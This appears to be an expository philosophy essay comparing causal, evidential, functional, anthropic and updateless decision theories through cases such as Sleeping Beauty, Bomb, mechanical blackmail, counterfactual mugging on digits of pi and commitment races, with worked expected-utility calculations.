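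Of the four combinations, only the thirder who follows CDT avoids both kinds of Dutch book. But the argument counts against conditioning on one's choice *after* updating. If Beauty had conditioned on whole policies before the experiment, she would have refused the second bet, because accepting it in every white or black room loses $3 on average.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that looking for the right credence is the wrong place to start. The usual ways of fixing a probability give two answers for Sleeping Beauty, who should assign heads a probability of 1/3 if we count how often she is right per waking, and 1/2 if we count per experiment. Dutch book arguments don't settle the question either, because they depend on how she treats her other bets.

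Anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, the agent's utilities, and the links between her decision and those of her copies, all of which both camps accept. A *linking* is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "we will choose alike". It is *self-confirming* if it becomes true when both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe that they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true, but if they believe that they will choose differently, both defect and the belief is false. An agent who follows ADT adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

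For the £1 coupon, Beauty's copies will all buy or all refuse. If she wants as much money as possible for a shared cause, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

so she pays up to 67p. If she cares instead about how well off her copies are on average, two winning copies count for no more than one. Buying is then worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, and she pays up to 50p. She behaves like a thirder in one case and like a halfer who follows CDT in the other, although the coin and the chances are the same.

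Selfish copies are harder, because "selfish" has more than one meaning. Suppose a coin toss creates two people if it lands tails, and only one of them, chosen at random, if it lands heads. An agent who cares only about what happens to her own body pays up to 67p. An agent who would care about whichever person existed if the coin landed heads pays up to 50p.

Armstrong applies ADT to Nick Bostrom's puzzle of the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories are equally likely on the physical evidence, but one implies a vastly larger universe. In a simple version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who reasons as a thirder is almost certain that he is in the large universe before anyone does an experiment. Under ADT, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds. One who wants everyone to win as much as possible bets on the large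 universe at a trillion trillion to one, but this is no longer strange, because if he wins, a trillion trillion others win too.

Armstrong describes ADT as the version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind, and he claims only that following it brings certain gains. The theory is incomplete for agents who aren't identical. They may disagree about which linking to adopt, since different linkings divide the gains differently, and ADT has no rule for settling the disagreement.

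### Does the credence question remain?

Many philosophers think that ADT replaces a question about what to believe with one about what to do. Beauty can wonder how the coin landed even if nobody offers her a bet, and the physicists in Bostrom's story want to know which theory is true. ADT can guide the philosopher's bets without settling what he should expect. It also doesn't show that these questions about belief have no answer. Two agents who pay 67p and 50p for the same coupon might agree about how likely tails is and differ only in how they value money that goes to their copies.

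A case from *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) illustrates the point without involving any decisions. A car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and the passenger has no control over it. Before the trip, her credence that it will leave at the first exit is 1/2. If she finds herself at an exit and counts as thirders do, her credence that she is at the first is 2/3, so her credence that the car leaves there falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Aumann and his colleagues hold that probabilities can change in this way without new information. Halfers deny this, and the passenger has no choice to make that could remove the disagreement.

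Halfers can also accept everything about the bets and still keep their credence of 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem, so his Dutch book doesn't undermine that credence. This answer is fair, but a halfer who adopts EDT to give it still has to address Conitzer's rooms example.

The credence also matters for a causal decision theorist who suspects she is in a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills box B at random. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes only that box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty.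 A halfer's credence that she is the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3.

With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing on either credence. But suppose the small prize is $400,000. One-boxing is still the better plan, worth $750,000 on average compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder who follows CDT values one-boxing at 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, more than two-boxing. For a halfer who follows CDT, the difference is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so she takes both boxes and does worse on average.

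Cooper and colleagues extend the method to agents who merely resemble each other. In one example, the probability that a woman's twin cooperates rises with the probability that she does, but not in direct proportion. She can model the twin as running three simulations of her and usually following the majority. The twin chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one real woman, and her credence that she is the real one is 1/7. With credences like these, CDT permits the plan she would have chosen in advance.

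If the twin runs simulations, that credence is reasonable. If the twin doesn't, the woman has to think it likely that she is part of somebody else's reasoning, and her main evidence is that believing this makes CDT give the right answer. The method also fails in some cases where a small change in the agent's plan can abruptly change another party's behaviour, because no reasonable credence makes CDT agree with the best plan.

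## Can it be rational to take an action known to be worse?

An agent who follows the best plan must sometimes do something she can see will leave her worse off. An agent who follows FDT leaves $1,000 in the transparent box even though the million is already in front of her. MacAskill and Schwarz both think this is a mistake, and they have described cases in which an agent who follows FDT must give up much more.

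### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box she would take. If the predictor expected the agent to take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one; otherwise she put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor explains that she expected the agent to take the right box and so put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

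Under EDT and CDT, she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the box with the bomb. FDT has her suppose that her decision function returns "left" when she sees a bomb. The simulation would then have returned "left" too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would keep her $100. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, she makes this supposition while looking at evidence that it is false.

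The table shows how the two policies do before the predictor has acted.

| On seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left box | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, dies |
| Takes the right box | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

Taking the left box costs her, on average, a trillion trillionth of the value she puts on her life, and taking the right box costs her almost exactly $100. The left box is therefore cheaper unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. The predictor could also be much less accurate. If she values her life at $1,000,000, as in the earlier examples, FDT recommends the left box whenever the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

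MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. He says it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each action would get her should take the action with the highest utility. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, and here she has none. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe. MacAskill answers that this depends on what counts as evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

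Wei Dai points out, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left box, she takes it, and what the real agent would do on seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction. UDT then agrees that the real agent should pay the $100. The objection therefore applies only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. But then the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about herself. Her choice then matters to her only if she is real, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. Since the left box will kill her if she is real, she should take the right box.

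UDT can't give her this advice, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark any person in them as "me". Dai thinks this may not matter for an artificial agent, which needn't have selfish values of this kind, but is a problem for people, who probably do have them. Another commenter says that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to taking the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but isn't sure what to say to someone who didn't commit herself and now sees a bomb.

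### Mechanical blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a less gruesome case, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for FDT. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When the program runs, it sends the agent a letter.

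EDT and CDT both recommend paying, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely run the program on anyone who follows either theory. An agent who follows FDT reasons that if her decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen it and sent no letter. The agent therefore refuses, and a perfect predictor never blackmails her.

Suppose instead that the blackmailer sometimes expects a refuser to pay, with probability e, and always recognises people who will pay. The average losses are

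Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

So FDT recommends refusing when e is below 0.001, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. (They then say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That must be a slip, because refusing would cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which it would cost $1,100.)

At an error rate of 0.09%, 10,000 people who would refuse can expect to receive nine letters and lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 people who would pay lose $10 million. But each of the nine refusers who gets a letter loses $1 million when she could have prevented the loss by paying $1,000. Under FDT she should still refuse, even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her.

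Schwarz finds this absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 and is sure that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone. He thinks that she should obviously pay. FDT considers what would happen if she had never received the threat, but she has received it, and she can't now choose otherwise. (If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. With a less reliable blackmailer, both theories tell her to pay.)

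Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a deterministic world CDT also considers impossible events, since it evaluates options that the agent won't take. If that is legitimate, they see no reason why an agent shouldn't imagine her decision function returning something else. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that FDT involves magic, but it doesn't remove the difference that bothers Schwarz. The victim can see that she has been threatened, so imagining that she never was contradicts her evidence, whereas imagining that she sends the dollar does not. Schwarz points out that FDT can even evaluate refusing by considering only situations in which nobody has threatened the agent and she therefore doesn't refuse.

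A reader commenting on Schwarz's essay quotes a defender of FDT who says that the person receiving the threat might be a hypothetical version of the agent whom the blackmailer is only imagining, and probably is if that person would refuse. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He seems to be right unless the blackmailer predicts by running detailed simulations, in which case his confidence may be misplaced, as it may be in Bomb.

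### Judging a rule by all its cases

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends taking the left box. Someone who would take it has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of ever seeing a bomb. He compares the person who does see one to a gambler who accepts a bet with the same chance of losing, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Demski thinks a single explosion doesn't show that FDT is bad, just as a single loss doesn't show that a betting strategy is bad.

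The comparison supports the policy better than it supports the act. The gambler has nothing left to decide after the dice have landed, but the agent in front of the bomb can still get out of her bet for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees that she has lost and can cancel the bet for a small fee, but refuses because it was a good bet when she made it.

Demski gives another argument for judging the choice by its prior odds. He thinks every decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction". In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's simulation and her tiny error rate. He thinks we should assess agents by how they do across the whole procedure, including the cases where no bomb appears. If MacAskill had described only a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, FDT would recommend paying the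 fee. And if the predictor never made mistakes, the agent would have to consider taking the left box in a situation where doing so is logically impossible.

MacAskill objects that prior odds are a poor standard. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her prior she should choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. Demski replies that we use the prior to rank policies, and that eating whichever sandwich one turns out to like is a better policy than always eating avocado. This answers the example, because nobody's forecast of her choice affects which sandwich she likes. It doesn't show that someone should rely on her prior when the policy that is best by that prior requires an action she now knows is worse, as in Bomb.

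A reader of Schwarz's essay observes that the situations where FDT does worse than CDT are impossible if predictors are perfect and rare if they are good but imperfect. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, FDT does worse than CDT in Bomb, blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem. He admits he can't prove that his test is the better one.

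Defenders of FDT therefore also appeal to what CDT recommends. A follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to taking the left box if she could, as she would in other problems with predictors. So CDT recommends that she become someone who violates Guaranteed Payoffs. FDT doesn't recommend that its followers become a different kind of agent, at least in the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares call fair. They argue that even a follower of FDT holding the blackmailer's letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT for a day, because she supposes that if FDT allowed such a switch, blackmailers would have known and threatened her more often.

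### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Causal decision theorists can accept all of this and still say that taking the left box is irrational. They can appeal to the principle "Don't make things worse", which is close to MacAskill's and says that it is never rational to do something that will definitely leave one worse off than an alternative would. In cases like Bomb, a theory can't both satisfy this principle and recommend itself to someone who is about to meet the predictor, so one has to decide which matters more.

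MacAskill argues that a correct theory needn't recommend itself. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Utilitarians hold that right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing, but someone who tries to calculate this before every act may seem to treat other people as mere means, and so do less good than someone who has never heard of utilitarianism. That would be a reason not to think like a utilitarian, but it wouldn't show that utilitarianism is false.

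MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about which procedure an agent should run, whereas EDT and CDT are criteria for judging acts. He suggests that a causal decision theorist should apply her criterion to everything, including acts, rules and character, a view he calls "global" CDT. It can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act but that, if other people can tell what sort of person one is, the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. He sees no contradiction in this, because the act and the disposition are different things.

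Demski doesn't think the distinction defeats the case for FDT. He holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should take the best acts. On his view, a theory fails to connect dispositions and acts if it implies that a disposition is ideal but the acts it leads to are wrong. He adds that a global theory can also evaluate what an algorithm should return when given the details of Bomb, and that the best answer by that measure is "left". MacAskill can agree with this and still maintain that, once the agent sees the bomb, she would do better if her algorithm malfunctioned.

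This disagreement is hard to settle because both sides agree about which policy was best before the prediction and which act has the better result now. Demski's requirement that the best policy consist of the best acts is attractive, but someone who accepts "Don't make things worse" has no reason to grant it.

Some people defend FDT by asking what sort of agent one would want to be, and MacAskill replies to them separately. He quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. He says that depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. If a predictor had died long ago and he could see what was in his daughter's boxes when she couldn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. He also wouldn't want her to run any of these theories at every moment, because no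 human brain could do the calculations. The best procedure for a real person is probably a collection of rough rules, which wouldn't look much like FDT.

### Having children and holding grudges

Schwarz offers one case in which he thinks that FDT makes its followers' lives worse with no compensating benefit. A woman is wondering whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. So FDT tells her to have children. (In Schwarz's version, the person choosing is the narrator.)

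The result depends on the numbers. Suppose that she values a life without children at 10, a miserable life with them at 6, and not existing at 0. Let r be the probability that she wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having children. Then

Output "have children": 6

Output "don't": (1 − r) × 10

so FDT recommends having children if r is above 0.4. A follower of CDT takes her own existence as given, compares 10 with 6, and stays childless.

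A reader objects that the story can't extend back through the whole family. If every ancestor followed FDT and existed only because a parent had reasoned this way, the first of them would have had no reason to have children, and nobody after him would exist. Schwarz replies that he never meant the links between generations to be certain. He also sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. FDT's defenders could say that its followers are more likely to exist, which the woman does value. But people who never exist don't appear in any comparison of how well each theory's followers live, and among those who do exist, the childless are happier. FDT's defenders can't easily dismiss the case as unfair either, because the woman's choice is related to her father's in much the same way as the twins' choices are related in the prisoner's dilemma, which they use to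 support FDT.

Schwarz accepts that it is often useful to be someone who resists threats and cooperates with similar people, and that evolution might have favoured such people. But he thinks changing what an agent wants, instead of how she chooses, can bring these benefits. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, the twins serve two years in total if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore sometimes better and never worse, so CDT recommends it.

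Pride can do the same for a victim of blackmail. In another of Schwarz's examples, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, though doing so would also expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald would rather see them both exposed than give in, under CDT he should refuse, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. If she misjudges him and threatens him anyway, refusing is still the option he prefers, so he doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

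This is a good explanation of why people have some of their attitudes. It has drawbacks as a way of designing an agent, because a proud agent will also spend money on revenge when nobody has predicted him. Concern for others also won't make anyone leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz isn't worried about that, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

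### Keeping faith with one's past self

The general commitment behind Son of CDT suggests a way to treat these choices outside decision theory. An agent who has made that commitment can refuse the blackmailer out of loyalty to her past self, without claiming that refusing is the rational choice or that it changes the past.

This lets a causal decision theorist agree with the other side that making the resolution is a good idea, since blackmailers who know about it will leave the agent alone. Neither side has to say that CDT is wrong about the act itself.

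But the proposal can differ from FDT in Bomb, the case where FDT is hardest to defend. If the long-dead predictor ran her simulation before the agent made any resolution, Son of CDT would pay the $100, just as it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging when the prediction came first. FDT makes no exception for earlier predictions. One could extend the resolution to cover commitments the agent could never have made, but it would then be strange to say that the agent was keeping a commitment.

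Suppose she did make the resolution in time, and now sees the bomb. If she is psychologically unable to break her resolution, she has no choice to assess. If she can break it, she needs a reason not to. Her reputation doesn't matter, since she is alone in the universe and nobody will predict her again. If she cares more about loyalty to her past self than about her life, taking the left box isn't worse by her own standards, and Guaranteed Payoffs permits it, as it permits Donald's pride. If she doesn't care that much, she would still be doing something she knows is worse. A promise to another person can bind someone who no longer wants to keep it, but people ordinarily think they can release themselves from promises made only to themselves.

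So the proposal gives people who value this kind of loyalty a good way to describe what they are doing, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to take the left box.

### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper approaches the question by simulation instead of argument. He has agents with different decision rules play a game for payoffs, then copies the successful ones and removes the unsuccessful ones. He hopes to show that agents willing to pay have an advantage by showing that they spread.

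His first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the agents always defect (as followers of CDT would), a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a 90% accurate signal of the opponent's type. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent. Their average payoff in the first generation is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

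Topper ran this game with 10,000 agents for 750 generations. In each generation he copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a new type at random. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed. FDT came to dominate the population. When he weakened the signal to 60% accuracy or less, cooperating was never worthwhile for the FDT agents, so they defected and did exactly as well as CDT agents. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over. FDT also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

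Topper then started with a large majority of CDT agents, and FDT still won in the end. He concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents, but not vice versa. But without the random changes of type, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. Those changes push the types towards equal numbers whatever their merits, so they probably caused much of FDT's early growth in this run, rather than its payoffs.

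The second game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An agent who would leave the small prize averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910. One who would take both averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT took over quickly, even when every agent in the first generation followed CDT. The predictor could have been much worse. If she is right with probability p, leaving the small prize has the higher average when

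(2p − 1) × large prize > p × small prize

which with these prizes means that p must be above about 0.53. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. If the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too close together, FDT recommends taking both boxes, and the two theories earn the same.

Topper argues that people live in something like this environment, because they can partly read one another's intentions. If they couldn't, he says, poker would involve only studying the cards. People benefit from being trustworthy if others are even modestly good at recognising trustworthiness and reward it.

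That is plausible, but it supports a disposition, not a theory of rational choice. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity, but an EDT agent could also cooperate in the first game by treating her own cooperation as evidence about a similar opponent. In the second game, an agent built to leave the small prize without reasoning would have spread as fast as FDT did, and so would an agent who followed CDT but was too proud to take both boxes.

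The simulations also measure average payoffs, and causal decision theorists already accept that these are higher for people whom predictors expect to take one box. If Topper had simulated Bomb with a billion agents, the followers of CDT would have paid $100 each, and almost certainly no follower of FDT would have died. MacAskill would have predicted the same result. His objection is about what an agent should do once she sees the bomb, and such an agent would almost certainly never appear in the simulation.

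## From which state of knowledge should an updateless agent choose?

UDT leaves the choice of prior to whoever uses it. In McAllister's version, the user must specify, among other things, the histories that each candidate program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". Choosing a prior is easy for a coin toss, because everyone agrees about the chances before the toss. It is harder when the agent could have found the answer just by thinking, because it is unclear how much of that thinking the prior should include.

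### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so she asks for the $100.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has credence 0.5 that it is odd, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Then the agent does the calculation and gets 8. Under UDT, it should pay if its prior leaves out the result of the calculation and refuse if its prior includes it. With a coin, tails had at least been possible, but here the agent could receive the $10,000 only if the digit were odd, which contradicts arithmetic.

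Nesov thinks this difference is less important than it looks. If someone picks the position of the digit at random, agents that always pay come out ahead on average, just as they do with a coin, because about half of all positions hold odd digits. A random position also prevents the predictor from choosing a digit she already knows to be even. But the uncertainty is then about which position comes up, and the puzzle returns if the position is fixed.

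If the digit were odd, the predictor would need to know whether the agent would pay if it were even, and it is also unclear how she could find out. If she ran the agent, it would calculate the digit, see that it was odd, and never face the choice of whether to pay. Nesov suggests that she could edit the agent's program, replacing the part that checks whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", and run the rest. One reader objects that the result would depend on how she made the edit, and asks what she would do about "if 1 were even". Nesov replies that this edit would be much harder because so much of the agent's knowledge depends on 1 being odd, but he thinks the same idea applies. The predictor could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. That test has a definite result, but an agent that checks the digit will know she is lying.

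If predictors do edit programs, an agent whose calculation gives an even digit can't tell whether the digit is even or somebody has altered the calculation. It should then remain uncertain about the digit, which gives it a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about impossible cases.

### Designing a successor

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for leaving the calculation out of the prior. An AI has to write a program that will face Nesov's predictor. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps whatever the program wins. Deciding whether the program should pay is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should make the program pay. The program will then pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

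*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes the resulting conflict. A slow agent should pay, and a fast agent that finds the answer obvious seemingly shouldn't. Yet a slow agent that designed a fast one would want it to pay. One workshop proposal is for an agent to refuse to calculate certain things and inherit its designers' credences about mathematics.

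That is a reasonable answer for agents that people build. The designers will prefer a prior that includes everything they know, so the agent would ignore only the mathematics they hadn't worked out. They know that 2 + 2 = 4 and wouldn't want the agent to pay in a bet about it. But a person deciding for herself has no designer, and she has known different amounts of mathematics at different ages. She can't choose as if she knew none, because she needs arithmetic to compare policies.

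### Paying for something the agent knows is false

Suppose an agent fixes its prior before doing much arithmetic, and the prior gives credence 0.1 to the claim that 91 is prime. Every day for 1,000 days, an honest predictor tells the agent that 91 isn't prime and asks for $1. If 91 had been prime, she would have given $20 a day to an agent that would pay on being told that it wasn't. By the prior, paying is worth

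0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $1 = $1.10 a day

On the first afternoon, the agent works out that 91 is 7 × 13, but it keeps paying and ends up $1,000 poorer. It would have kept the money if it had spent a few seconds on division before fixing its prior.

An agent that pays after an unlucky coin toss also loses money, so one loss doesn't show that the policy is bad. But a coin lands each way about half the time, whereas a poor prior may not match any actual frequency. Suppose the agent faces 100 claims like this one and gives each a credence of 0.1. If ten are true, it gains 10 × $20,000 − 90 × $1,000 = $110,000. If only one is true, it loses 99 × $1,000 − $20,000 = $79,000. An agent that updates and refuses to pay breaks even in both cases.

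An updateless agent could protect itself if its prior included the possibility that it was overconfident about such claims. Its policy might then be to stop paying once the early claims had turned out true much less than a tenth of the time. Dai's urn example showed that UDT is compatible with this kind of learning. But the prior has to include the possibility from the start, and an agent that fixes its prior early will leave out many possibilities because it hasn't thought of them yet.

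### Races to commit

An agent may nevertheless want to fix its policy early if it is bargaining with someone who can predict it. Suppose two agents must each either insist on the larger share of something or give way. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | The other gives way | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 5 | 1 |
| Insists | 9 | −20 |

An agent that waits to see what the other does can always avoid the −20 by giving way if the other insists. But if the other knows this, she can commit to insisting and get the 9. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first. Suppose each has credence 0.9 that the other will give way. Committing to insist then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, while giving way has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so both commit to insisting and get −20.

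In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto explains why updateless agents are prone to this. They want to decide how to respond to other agents before learning anything about them, and even thinking about another agent is a way of learning about it. If an agent thinks long enough to predict that the other will insist, its best response is to give way, so it may prefer to commit before thinking. Soto quotes Demski's description of this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

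A reader of Soto's post tried to find a good policy and couldn't. Giving way to committed opponents encourages others to commit, but two agents that never give way get the worst result when they meet. The race depends on what the agents believe, since with these payoffs committing is better only if an agent's credence that the other will give way is above 0.84. Soto isn't sure how common such confident priors are.

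### Learning against commitment

Soto argues that agents face the same trade-off over every fact they could learn. Knowing a digit of pi might be useful, but an agent that lets its choices depend on the digit will do worse, judged by its prior, if it meets Nesov's predictor. If the agent knew that it would need the digit only for a television quiz, it could calculate the digit then and forget it afterwards. But an agent usually doesn't know what situations it will face or which facts will matter in them.

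Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then decided which facts to act on, its decision would depend on everything it had learned. An agent that knows its opponent has committed to insisting will see that it does better by using that knowledge, and the opponent can exploit this.

Yudkowsky objects in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the past self still had to decide which actions should depend on which facts, and that no rule for making that decision is right for every set of beliefs an agent might have. Agents with different priors will choose different policies, and those policies may conflict. Yudkowsky is right that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, but his answer doesn't settle which past self an agent should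 follow.

Some people expect superintelligent AI systems to cooperate easily because they will be updateless. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them would settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness and avoid races to commit. Greater intelligence might not help, because bargaining with equally capable systems may be like playing Go against a copy of oneself. As a system improves, it gets better at beating humans, but a copy of it is no easier to beat. He also compares an updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and is likely to go broke. Agents that update might last longer, though they might lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them.

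### Making the theory computable

Even if everyone agreed on a prior, there would be far too many policies to compare. In *UDT1.01*, Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), tried to find a version of updateless decision theory that a computer could run.

In the first post of *UDT1.01*, Appel shows how quickly the number of policies grows when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose that in each round an agent takes one of two actions, then makes one of two observations. Over five rounds it can face 31 situations, so it has 2³¹, or about two billion, policies to compare. Over ten rounds, there are 1,023 situations and about 10³⁰⁸ policies.

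The prior has to contain even more information, because each observation might depend on the agent's whole policy. Appel complains that people put all this information into the description of a problem without saying where it comes from. No method can do well in every environment of this kind, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards only that policy. Appel concludes that further progress requires assumptions that rule out most of these environments.

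If we assume that the chances of each observation change in proportion to changes in the chances of the agent's actions, the agent has to know only how its behaviour in each situation affects what happens in every other situation. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* simplifies this further by having the agent estimate only how its behaviour in each situation affects its overall expected utility. For example, an agent might know that it generally does better by keeping secrets without knowing when this helps. Appel's formulas give the following rough figures for the ten-step problem.

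| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| How every policy affects every observation | 4 × 10³¹¹ |
| How each action in each situation affects every other situation | 2 million |
| How each action in each situation affects expected utility | 2,000 |

That is an enormous reduction, but the last figure still doubles with each extra step. Appel thinks grouping similar situations could solve this, but has no principled way to group them. Appel also hasn't managed to combine the method with logical induction. By December 2025, Diffractor's page for the series listed five of the ten planned posts, but not the eighth, which was supposed to contain the algorithm.

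### Updating on some facts and not others

Most proposals for avoiding these difficulties let an agent update on some of what it learns. The table shows how an agent would act in the earlier examples, depending on what it ignores when it chooses its policy.

| What the agent ignores | Coin has landed heads | Digit of pi is even | 91 isn't prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
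| Observations | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Observations and difficult calculations | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Observations and nearly all calculations | Pays | Pays | Pays |

A commenter on Soto's post favours ignoring observations but updating on calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it can still cooperate in the more realistic problems with predictors. But it won't pay in the digit-of-pi problem, so it gives up the $4,950 that a policy of paying was worth before the digit was calculated. The commenter accepts this loss because such offers are probably rare, and adds that the agent could sometimes avoid it by binding itself or building another agent.

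Soto raises two problems. The first is that it may be unclear what counts as a calculation, since the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp line between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter answers that the agent should update on whatever it calculates internally. This rule is clear enough, but it has an odd result. An agent refuses to pay if it calculates the digit itself but pays if it reads the digit from a calculator's display, because reading the display counts only as an observation. The second problem is that opponents may not follow the same rule. If an agent updates on its own reasoning about an opponent, it will give way to an opponent that has already committed. It could commit to resisting, but it would have to do so before it had thought much about the matter, so it might commit to something foolish.

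Appel suggests using different beliefs for different kinds of effect. For the ordinary consequences of an act, the agent uses its current beliefs. If the act matters because somebody predicted it earlier, the agent uses the beliefs it had before the effects of that prediction reached it. If the act matters only in a case that didn't come about, such as the coin landing tails, the agent uses the beliefs it had just before it learned how things turned out. At that point it knew as much as it could while still being able to make a commitment. An agent that follows this rule pays in the digit-of-pi case, using its credences from just before it finished the calculation.

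Appel treats the resulting commitments as promises that the agent can break if much more is at stake than its past self expected. This limits the damage from a poor prior, but it also means that other agents can't rely on the promises completely. The rule also doesn't help an agent that learned a fact when it knew very little else, because the beliefs it has to use were poor too.

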